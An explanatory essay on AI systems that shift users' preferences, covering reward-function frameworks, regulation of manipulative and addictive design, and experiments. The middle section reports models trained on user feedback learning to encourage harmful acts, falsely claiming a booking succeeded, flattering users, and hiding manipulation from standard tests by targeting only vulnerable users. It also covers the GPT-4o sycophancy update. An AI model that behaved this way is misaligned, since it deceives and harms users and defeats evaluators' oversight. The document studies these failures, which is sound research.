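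*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, the assistant may have learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up content with her diet, though this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

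### A reward function that changes

Most methods of training AI systems assume that a person has one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues model a reward function that can change. At each step, the person's state, θ, determines how she would score anything the system does. The system's action then affects both the outside world and her next θ, so she can give a high score tomorrow to an action she would score low today.

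θ covers everything that affects her scores, including her beliefs and moods as well as her tastes. The jazz listener's θ changes if she loses her taste for jazz, but also if she learns something true about pop. The framework can show that a system has an incentive to change people without showing whether it would do so by informing them.

Carroll and colleagues define influence relative to a baseline in which the system does nothing. People change under the baseline too, because they grow older and meet other people. A policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, influences a person if it changes the probabilities of the different courses her θ could take, compared with the baseline. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that maximises it influences her.

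This definition doesn't require intention, and it includes side effects. For example, if developers rewarded a system only for acting unpredictably, and unpredictable actions happened to change people, the objective would still create an influence incentive.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, a recommender system can show him some, which turns him into a believer, or do nothing, which leaves him as he naturally is. Bob rates seeing conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once he believes in them, he rates seeing more at 100 and being left alone at −100.

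Suppose the system maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives each push when it happens. He gives the first −100, because he is not yet a believer, and each later one 100.

| Steps the system counts | Total if it pushes every time | Total if it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | −100 + 100 = 0 | 20 |
| 3 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |

Influencing Bob scores higher than leaving him alone once the objective covers at least three steps. Over ten steps, influencing him scores 800 and leaving him alone scores 100. Carroll and colleagues argue that many recommender systems have a similar objective, because they add up clicks over time and each click reflects the user's preferences when she makes it.

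They also prove a more general result for cases with two possible states, where the system can permanently change the person. If the best long-run average score is higher after the change than without it, this objective will reward the change as long as the system looks far enough ahead.

Lowering Bob's first score from −100 until it outweighs everything that follows would not resolve the conflict, even if becoming a believer is that bad for him. If Bob may lower his score to prevent the change, the believer may raise his own scores to secure it, and neither has a reason to stop. Their scores have no common scale, as with the jazz listener's old and new tastes. A recommender that counts minutes of viewing avoids this problem only by assuming that a minute is worth the same to Bob before and after the change.

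### Eight objectives and how they fail

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table, *R*(*t*, θ) is the score the person would give step *t* if she were in state θ. Her state is θ<sub>0</sub> at the start, θ<sub>*t*</sub> at step *t* and θ<sub>*H*</sub> at the end, and Σ adds up the scores for all *H* steps. When outcomes depend on chance, the system maximises the expected total.

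| Objective | What the system maximises | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ *R*(*t*, θ<sub>*t*</sub>) | Steering: it pays to turn people into higher scorers |
| Final | Σ *R*(*t*, θ<sub>*H*</sub>) | Steering: only the changed person's view counts |
| Initial | Σ *R*(*t*, θ<sub>0</sub>) | Lock-in, and sometimes steering |
| Natural shifts | Σ Σ<sub>θ</sub> *P*(θ<sub>*t*</sub> = θ if the system does nothing) × *R*(*t*, θ) | No credit for improving on how she would have changed anyway, and sometimes steering |
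| Constrained | Σ *R*(*t*, θ<sub>*t*</sub>), using only policies that do not influence her | Often inaction |
| Myopic | *R*(*t*, θ<sub>*t*</sub>) for the present step alone | Steering that pays at once, and weaker performance |
| Privileged | Σ *R*(*t*, θ\*), where θ\* is a state the designer selects | Someone has to select θ\*, and steering is still possible |
| Unambiguously desirable | No single total: for every θ she could reach, Σ *R*(*t*, θ) must be at least as high as if the system did nothing | Often inaction |

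The final objective is even easier to exploit than the real-time one. A single push is enough, because the believer later gives that push a score of 100. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the usual way of training AI assistants resembles this objective, since raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

Scoring an AI system by its user's initial preferences seems to remove the incentive to change them, but it can also preserve bad ones. The method works if a user, Bob, starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he already believes them when the developers measure his preferences, the system will keep him believing them, and will even push him back if he recovers. Measuring his preferences again every month may not help, since he would ask for more conspiracy theories each time.

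The initial objective can also lead a system to change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet, whether or not it would make him happy, but does nothing about it. An assistant with this objective urges him to write. He becomes a poet and hates it, but the assistant keeps urging him because his earlier self would have approved. The natural-shifts objective gives the same result, because Derek would have kept longing to be a poet if the assistant had done nothing. So does the privileged objective if the designer selects Derek's initial preferences as θ\*.

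The last objective in the table allows the system to influence the person only if every self the person could become would rank the result at least as high as having no system. Among the policies that meet this condition, the system picks one that cannot be made better for one self without making it worse for another. In Bob's case, only inaction meets the condition. The same would be true for the jazz listener, because her old self objects to losing jazz.

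Carroll and colleagues say that this objective guarantees no harm to any self, but that depends on what counts as harm. A system that nudged Pettigrew's Unhappy Parent into adopting would satisfy the objective, because he preferred being a parent to not being one both before and after, even though adopting made him value both lives far less.

Carroll and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a ninth formula would do better. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she has exercised, she is full of energy and glad of it, and wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired. Her scores are the same as Bob's. Many people would accept the nudge and still object to what happened to Bob, but a formula that uses only the scores gives the same result in both cases.

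A designer could add information, such as whether the person would approve of being influenced that way. Carroll and colleagues' framework cannot directly record preferences about influence, but they suggest extending it so that people can score changes in themselves. This could distinguish Diana's case from Bob's if she would welcome the trainer's influence and he would not welcome the recommender's. The designer would again have to decide whether to ask Bob before or after his preferences change.

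### Why looking less far ahead is no cure

Influencing Bob benefits the system only from the third step on, so one might train systems to consider only the next step. This rules out some kinds of influence, because such a system cannot learn a five-step plan and has no reason to accept a loss now for a gain later.

Some kinds of influence raise a system's score immediately but lower it later. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, illustrated here with invented figures. A video with an honest title scores 5. One with a misleading title scores 8, but the viewer then stops trusting the service, and whatever it shows her on later visits scores only 1.

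Suppose a misleading title scores 8 on a user's visit and an honest one scores 5, but each visit after she has been misled scores only 1. A system that counts one visit chooses the misleading title. A system that counts three visits would get 8 + 1 + 1 = 10 by misleading her at once, and 5 + 5 + 8 = 18 by waiting until the third visit. If it makes a new three-visit plan at every visit, the third visit is always still ahead, so it keeps choosing the honest title. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

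Extending the horizon from one step to three therefore protects the viewer from clickbait but exposes Bob to conspiracy theories. A longer horizon helps when the harm eventually lowers the score, as it does when people lose trust, but makes matters worse when the influence itself raises later scores.

### What training on user feedback has produced

A system may not learn to act on an incentive. The first evidence that systems do came from simulated recommenders. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites two such studies, from 2022 and 2023, in which maximising feedback created incentives to influence users in harmful ways. Like other simulations of changing minds, these studies depend on assumptions about how people respond.

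Williams and colleagues then trained language models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, like those users give in chat products. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to behave safely. Language models also played the users, and in most settings these were copies of the same small model. The conversations started from about 128,000 different situations. After each round, the researchers trained the model towards replies that had pleased the simulated users and away from replies that had not.

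In one setting, users described a harmful temptation and rewarded encouragement, and the model learned to give it. In another, the model tried to book a ticket and failed without the user seeing, and it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to agree with users' political views, however extreme.

The setting closest to Bob's involved users who were undecided about doing something harmful. If they did it, they enjoyed it at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to do it. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up is unrealistic.

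Most people would not reward such replies, so the researchers repeated the first experiment with a mixture of users. Even when only 2 per cent of them rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify those users from clues about their character and behave well with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this model and the original. A company that checked only average behaviour would probably have missed the problem.

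Neither of two remedies worked reliably. Mixing in ordinary safety examples, up to 75 per cent of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's results on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of making a booking, which is harder to detect.

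When a trained model wrote out its reasoning before replying, it almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. This looks like planned manipulation, but such reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its reply.

Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour. The experiments are good evidence that training on exploitable feedback can produce manipulation without anyone asking for it. They are much weaker evidence about changed preferences, because the users were simulated, the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and the models mostly exploited weaknesses the users already had. Training over as many as ten exchanges was unstable and did not make the models noticeably more harmful, so the experiments do not test Carroll and colleagues' prediction about long horizons.

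Something similar happened a few months later in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, that flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In a small trial before the release, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update based on the users' response.

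In this episode, a developer treated users' approval as evidence of benefit and soon afterwards decided that this had been a mistake. Several things changed at once, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings. It is also unclear whether anyone's preferences changed in those few days.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help if people tire of flattery, as they tire of clickbait. But if people come to need agreement, as the experiments on flattering chatbots suggest they might, a system could also raise their long-term satisfaction by making them need it more.

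More recent work measures manipulation in trained models. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in Britain, the United States and India. Some of the participants' decisions had real stakes. The paper separately measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and behaviour change. Both measures are needed because the tactics can fail. But to find out whether training on user feedback causes the tactics, researchers would have to compare models trained with and without that feedback.

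### Capping how far a system may move people

Kanwal and Tran take it for granted that AI systems will influence preferences, and propose limits on how much. One part of their Constructive Alignment, which they call bounded influence, compares a person's average expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline. The gap at step *t* is

Δ(*t*) = *d*(average θ<sub>*t*</sub> with the system, average θ<sub>*t*</sub> under the baseline),

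where *d* is some measure of distance. The gaps added together must not exceed a budget *B*, and no single gap may exceed a limit δ.

The jazz listener's taste can be placed on an invented scale from 0 (only jazz) to 100 (only pop). She would stay at 10 without the service, but with it she moves to 20, 30 and 40 over three months. The gaps are therefore 10, 20 and 30, which total 60. If the limit on the total, *B*, is 50 and the limit on any one gap, δ, is 25, the service breaks both limits in the third month.

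Kanwal and Tran intend the single-step limit to control the speed of change, but their formula compares the listener with the baseline in the same month, not with herself a month earlier. A service that took her from 10 to 35 in one month would stay within the limit of 25, whereas the gradual change above breaks it. To limit speed, the formula would have to restrict how much the gap can grow from one month to the next.

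The budget would also force the service to push her back towards jazz if it had moved her to 20 and she happily stayed there, because the total would still rise by 10 a month and pass 50 in the sixth. And because the formula compares averages, the gap would be zero if a service pushed someone from 50 to either 0 or 100 on the toss of a coin. Carroll and colleagues' definition would count that as influence, because it compares the probabilities of all the possible courses.

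Designers could fix these details, but choosing the baseline is harder. If the listener had not joined this service, she might have relied on the radio and her friends, or joined a rival service that pushes pop just as hard. If the rival service is the baseline, even a large change in her taste would count as no influence. Even in the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues had to decide what doing nothing would mean for a news feed. They chose ordinary news and admitted that the choice was somewhat arbitrary.

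Kanwal and Tran say that the baseline should depend on the context, and that for an educational system it might be a human tutor. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable for someone already heading for addiction or violence, because a cap would then prevent the system from helping. In the example of the boy with the piano lessons, the teacher has a great influence on him compared with no lessons, but hardly any compared with an ordinary piano teacher. Choosing the right baseline therefore requires already knowing what kind of influence is acceptable.

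Besides bounding the system's influence, the proposal also requires that people endorse the whole course of events when they look back from its end. By itself, this requirement would have the same weakness as the final objective. The cap on influence is therefore important, because it limits how far a system can change people so that they endorse what happened.

### Norms that fit the system's role

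*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should stop treating the satisfaction of preferences as the goal. It argues that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, that these preferences vary with context and change over time, and that rational choice theory covers how to pursue preferences but not which ones are acceptable. Once a person's preferences have changed, it is unclear what it would mean to align a system with that person's preferences.

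They would instead align each system with standards that suit its social role. A system with a narrow task would follow criteria for that task, and a general assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. Everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on these standards.

Alice's assistant would then not have to decide whether her earlier or later preferences are the true ones. A good human assistant might remind her of what she had asked for, check that she had really changed her mind, and then order the food. Spending months talking her out of her worries to make her easier to please would break the norms of the job, even if she ended up delighted.

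Roles may also explain the difference between the piano lessons and the music service better than approval-based standards do. Parents send a child to a music teacher partly to change what he enjoys, and most people accept that as part of a teacher's job. Few subscribers ask a music service to change their taste. If the service's role is like a librarian's, it should help the listener find what she is looking for and perhaps suggest something new, but not try to replace her love of jazz.

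It isn't obvious, though, that a music service is like a librarian. Its owners might say it is more like a radio station. New products often have no settled role, and norms also change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticises methods that adopt one set of values as a fixed target, because societies' values shift between generations and sometimes abruptly. A system that enforced today's norms too firmly could do to a society what the initial objective does to Bob.

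*Positive Alignment* (2026) agrees that the standards of a role may sometimes override preferences. *Position* (2026) also rejects preference satisfaction, but argues that negotiation can fail in the same way. If the people negotiating have bad values, a fair procedure may endorse those values. For example, if the makers and users of a companion app are all happy for its users to depend on it, the norm they agree on will allow that. The paper calls for a minimum standard that no negotiation can lower, and accepts that this would rule out many preferences people have.

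The gap described in this reply is real, because a product could also shape the preferences its users bring to the negotiation. But somebody has to set the minimum, and people will disagree about it too. It is easier to agree that an assistant must not encourage addiction than to agree on how far it may lead someone from jazz to pop.

Once norms are agreed, developers have to train systems to follow them. If people rate how well each answer meets the norm, a system can learn to impress the raters. Williams and colleagues expect paid raters and AI judges to be vulnerable to this too, though a system usually knows less about a paid rater than about a user and so cannot exploit the rater's particular weaknesses.

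Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that models should learn each user's preferences about matters such as tone and detail, while rules about accuracy and safety stay the same for everyone. According to the paper, a single standard serves people with unusual needs badly and imposes the majority's tastes on them.

This is sensible for preferences that a system only has to discover. Gârbacea recognises that a personalised system could also shift people's preferences in commercially useful directions, and calls this "preference laundering". The proposed safeguards include letting users see, correct and delete what the system has learned about them. Those controls would help someone the system had misunderstood, but they would do less for the jazz listener, who would still like pop after deleting the service's record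 of that preference.

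## What the law prohibits

The law mostly protects people's decisions and health, and protects their preferences only indirectly. Suppose an AI system had chosen the hidden rhythm that made Martin love exercise. The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems, but it would probably not ban this one, because learning to love running did Martin no serious harm.

### The ban in the AI Act

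The ban, in Article 5(1)(a) of the Act, has applied since 2 February 2025. A company may not supply or use an AI system in the EU if all of these conditions hold:

- the system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique
- the technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect
- it appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made
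- what they do as a result causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to

A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explains how the European Commission, the EU's executive, interprets each condition. It recommends a narrow reading because the fines are so high. The guidelines are not binding, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*.

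The Act does not define the three kinds of technique. In the guidelines, a subliminal technique influences people without their being aware of it, for example through sounds too quiet to notice. Martin's rhythm would qualify. A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information. A purposefully manipulative technique is designed to influence people, or objectively aims to influence them, in a way that undermines their autonomy, typically by exploiting their biases or weaknesses. The guidelines say that manipulation is covert in most cases, but it can be open if people cannot control or resist its effect. A chatbot that openly begs a lonely user to stay could meet this condition.

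The ban can apply even if no human intended the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". The guidelines cover systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data, or from human feedback that rewards those techniques, as the models trained by Williams and colleagues did. The ban does not apply to incidental manipulation if the provider took appropriate precautions against likely harm. This exception is close to the view that a system is manipulative when its designers were negligent.

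The Commission draws on consumer law to assess whether a technique distorts behaviour. Authorities ask how an average member of the targeted group would respond, though they can consider a particular person if the manipulation is tailored to her. They need a plausible causal link between the technique and the behaviour, but they can act before the effect occurs.

The condition about informed decisions is demanding because a person has to understand her options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system may affect her behaviour. Few users of a recommender know that much about it. The guidelines add that even accurate information can mislead if presented in a distorting way. That would cover a music service that shows a jazz lover only the reviews by people who stopped liking jazz. But authorities also have to work out what she would have decided otherwise. This requires choosing a baseline,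 which is also a problem for the proposals to cap an AI system's influence.

Most influence on tastes falls outside the ban because it causes no significant harm. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and its significance depends on such things as how severe it is, how long it lasts and how vulnerable the people affected are. Two of the European Commission's examples of systems outside the ban resemble Martin's app and the jazz listener's service. One is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The other is a music platform that detects users' moods and recommends songs to match, while avoiding too many depressing ones. If the listener has merely come to prefer pop, she probably has no complaint under Article 5(1)(a), no matter how the service changed her taste.

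The ban may cover a companion app that makes its users emotionally dependent and puts them at risk of suicide, but not one that only makes them more engaged.

Under the guidelines, an app does not manipulate its users if it openly offers to use subliminal techniques to teach them a language and they freely agree. Martin's company could have made him a similar offer.

A second ban, in Article 5(1)(b), protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. It does not require that the system impair their decisions, since they may already be less able to make informed ones. The ban covers, for example, a game that learns each child's behaviour and uses unpredictable rewards to make the child play compulsively. Loneliness does not count as a vulnerability under this ban because anyone can be lonely, though exploiting it may still break the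 first ban.

### Slow changes in what people want

In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Matija Franklin and colleagues criticised a 2023 draft of the Act for covering only the manipulation of behaviour. A system could change someone's preferences now but affect their behaviour only much later, when people might not connect the two. For example, a game might give a fourteen-year-old boy a taste for gambling that costs him no money until he earns a salary. Franklin and colleagues proposed that the Act also ban systems that purposefully and materially manipulate preferences.

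*Missing Mechanisms of Manipulation in the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) criticised an earlier draft of the Act and called for the law to recognise harm to a person's time and to her right to an unmanipulated opinion. *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, argues that many small influences can add up to a profound change in someone's life. It also calls for companies to obtain informed consent before running experiments that materially alter people's behaviour.

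Lawmakers have since addressed some of these objections. The first draft covered only subliminal techniques, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the European Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive ones. The Commission also recognises in its guidelines that subliminal influence can affect how people form values and opinions, that psychological harm can accumulate, and that harm need not follow quickly. The gambling game could therefore break the ban if its makers could reasonably have foreseen the harm. A breach would still be hard to prove, because many other things will have influenced the boy before he earns a salary.

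The critics are still right that the Act does not protect tastes themselves. The ban does not cover a change in taste that leads to no significant harm, however manipulative the method.

Adding the word "preferences" would not be enough to fix this. Franklin and colleagues define a preference so broadly that it includes any process, conscious or not, that makes someone like or dislike something. Regulators would then have to decide which of the many influences on people's likings are manipulative, and the definition of manipulation is disputed. Requiring harm at least means they don't have to rule on matters of taste, such as whether a listener should prefer jazz or pop.

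The proposal to count lost time as harm seems more practical. In the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people set limits on their own use, so researchers did not have to decide how much was too much. A regulator could use similar evidence, but it would have to count only the time people wish they had spent differently.

### Addictive design under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission can therefore object to a design without showing that it impaired a particular person's decision.

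In February 2026, the European Commission made a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breached EU law. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender among the addictive features. The Commission also provisionally found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how these could harm its users, including children and vulnerable adults. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Commission thought constant new content could put people into "autopilot mode". The Commission suggested that TikTok change its design or risk a fine of up to 6 per cent of its parent company's worldwide turnover. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them.

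In July the Commission reached similar preliminary findings about Instagram and Facebook. The findings concerned infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026). Stanciuc (*EU*, 2026) reports that Meta would have to disable autoplay and infinite scroll or face fines of up to $12 billion.

These findings rely on the idea of self-control, because a person on autopilot acts on impulse and may have no lasting taste for what she watches.

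The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, from 6 November, describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the more someone interacts with a kind of video, the more of it TikTok recommends. The Commission thinks this can harm people's mental health when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. It objects to the effect of repeated exposure on users' health, and does not have to show that they developed a taste for sad videos. TikTok rejected these findings too, calling them "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). All these findings are preliminary, so they do not yet establish that either company broke the law.

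Consumer law could cover some designs that the other two laws don't. The Regulatory Review's *Protecting Consumers from the Dark* points out that dark patterns can change a user's preferences gradually as well as prompt an immediate purchase. In 2025 the Commission consulted the public on a planned Digital Fairness Act, which would update consumer law to deal with dark patterns and addictive design.

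### American cases about addiction

In the United States, much of the pressure on platforms has come from lawsuits. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming a young woman's health by designing their services to be addictive. She said she had become addicted as a child. In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), which was worth $6 million (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*).

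A much larger case against Meta went to trial in federal court in Oakland, California, in August. The states accused it of deliberately designing features that addict children, hiding this from the public, and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company put profit before safety and focused on how often and how long people used its products. The head of Instagram defended its record.

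About a week into the trial, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states. It also promised changes for young users of Facebook and Instagram, including a hard daily time limit, pauses, no push notifications during weekday school hours, stronger parental controls and limits on features such as "like" counts (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The judge approved the deal with 29 of the states on the day they announced it, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

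The measures Ortutay describes limit how long children use the feed and when it can interrupt them, but they don't change what it is trained to maximise. Because they also apply to a child's friends, they may help her out of a collective trap, which personal limits cannot do. Limiting "like" counts could also make children less likely to judge themselves by a number, though this would need testing.

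Critics have good reason to be careful with the word "addiction". Someone can use an app for hours because she enjoys it or because her friends are there. The phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues studied adult volunteers, so it does not show how common self-control problems are among children. After hearing about one person's life in detail, a jury can reasonably find that a design harmed her. The verdict is evidence about her case, but it does not measure how often the same design harms others. The settlement is even weaker evidence, since a company may settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial.

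### Is a personalised feed a mirror?

California also regulates feeds directly, under SB 976. Platforms may not send children "addictive feeds", which are personalised from their past behaviour, without verifiable consent from a parent. By default, platforms must turn personalisation off for children and limit their feeds to one hour a day. By 2027 companies must also assess whether a user is a child.

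Meta, TikTok and YouTube asked a federal court to block these parts of the law. They argued that selecting posts for a feed is speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court had held that a platform's decisions about which content to allow can be protected speech.

On 5 August 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block the law while the case continues, because he thought the companies were unlikely to win. *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains his reasoning. He called a personalised feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". A platform makes a value judgement when it bans posts encouraging self-harm, he reasoned, but it expresses no opinion about cats when it recommends cat videos, because its software has only predicted that someone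 will watch them.

Feeds do more than reflect people's tastes. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, people who switched to X's algorithm came to follow different accounts and hold somewhat different political views. The evidence that feeds change tastes is much weaker, but a feed can exaggerate a taste without changing it, as when someone watches one sad video out of curiosity and gets twenty more.

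The ruling does not depend on the metaphor of the feed as a mirror. Davila could accept that feeds shape their users' interests and still hold that ranking by predicted viewing time is not speech, just as a slot machine can strongly influence people without expressing an opinion. The law is easier to justify if feeds do influence children, since there would be little reason to protect them from feeds that only reflected their existing interests.

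The companies have a better objection to the line he draws between moderation and personalisation, which is that real feeds combine the two. The scoring rule that Brown reprints predicts what the user will do, but it also marks down clickbait, which reflects a judgement about which posts deserve attention. A law that restricts the whole ranking therefore restricts some editorial judgement. It might still be justified, especially for children, but a court would have to weigh the protection it gives them against the speech it restricts.

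### A right not to be manipulated

Sunstein has proposed a more general protection, a right not to be manipulated. A 2022 paper by Franklin and colleagues cited the idea as one guide to which ways of changing people's behaviour are acceptable. In his 2025 work, Sunstein accepts that manipulation is hard to define exactly but thinks an approximate definition is enough for a legal right.

He has also recognised that a general legal ban could be too vague and too broad, and has suggested that lawmakers start by banning particular practices. A company can then obey the law without deciding what counts as manipulation. If the law forbids notifications during school hours, for instance, the company only has to check the time. A regulator can also justify such a ban with evidence about that one practice, without showing that everything resembling it is harmful.

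When a law bans specific practices, companies can replace them with ones that lawmakers did not think of. For example, a law that forbids companion chatbots to beg users to stay would still allow them to promise one more piece of news, which worked better than begging in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues. An AI system that learns from its users' responses could find such substitutes without anyone looking for them. A general right would cover new tactics, but companies might not know whether a tactic was legal until a court ruled on it. Lawmakers could ban the clearest cases and let courts apply the general right to the rest.

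Such a right could protect tastes in a way the AI Act does not. If it covered manipulation that does no further harm, Martin could complain about the hidden rhythm even though it made him healthier and happier. It would not be enough for the jazz listener to show that the service changed her taste. She would have no case if the service had openly given her a free week of pop, but she might have one if it had learned when she was too tired to stop listening and used those hours to change what she liked.
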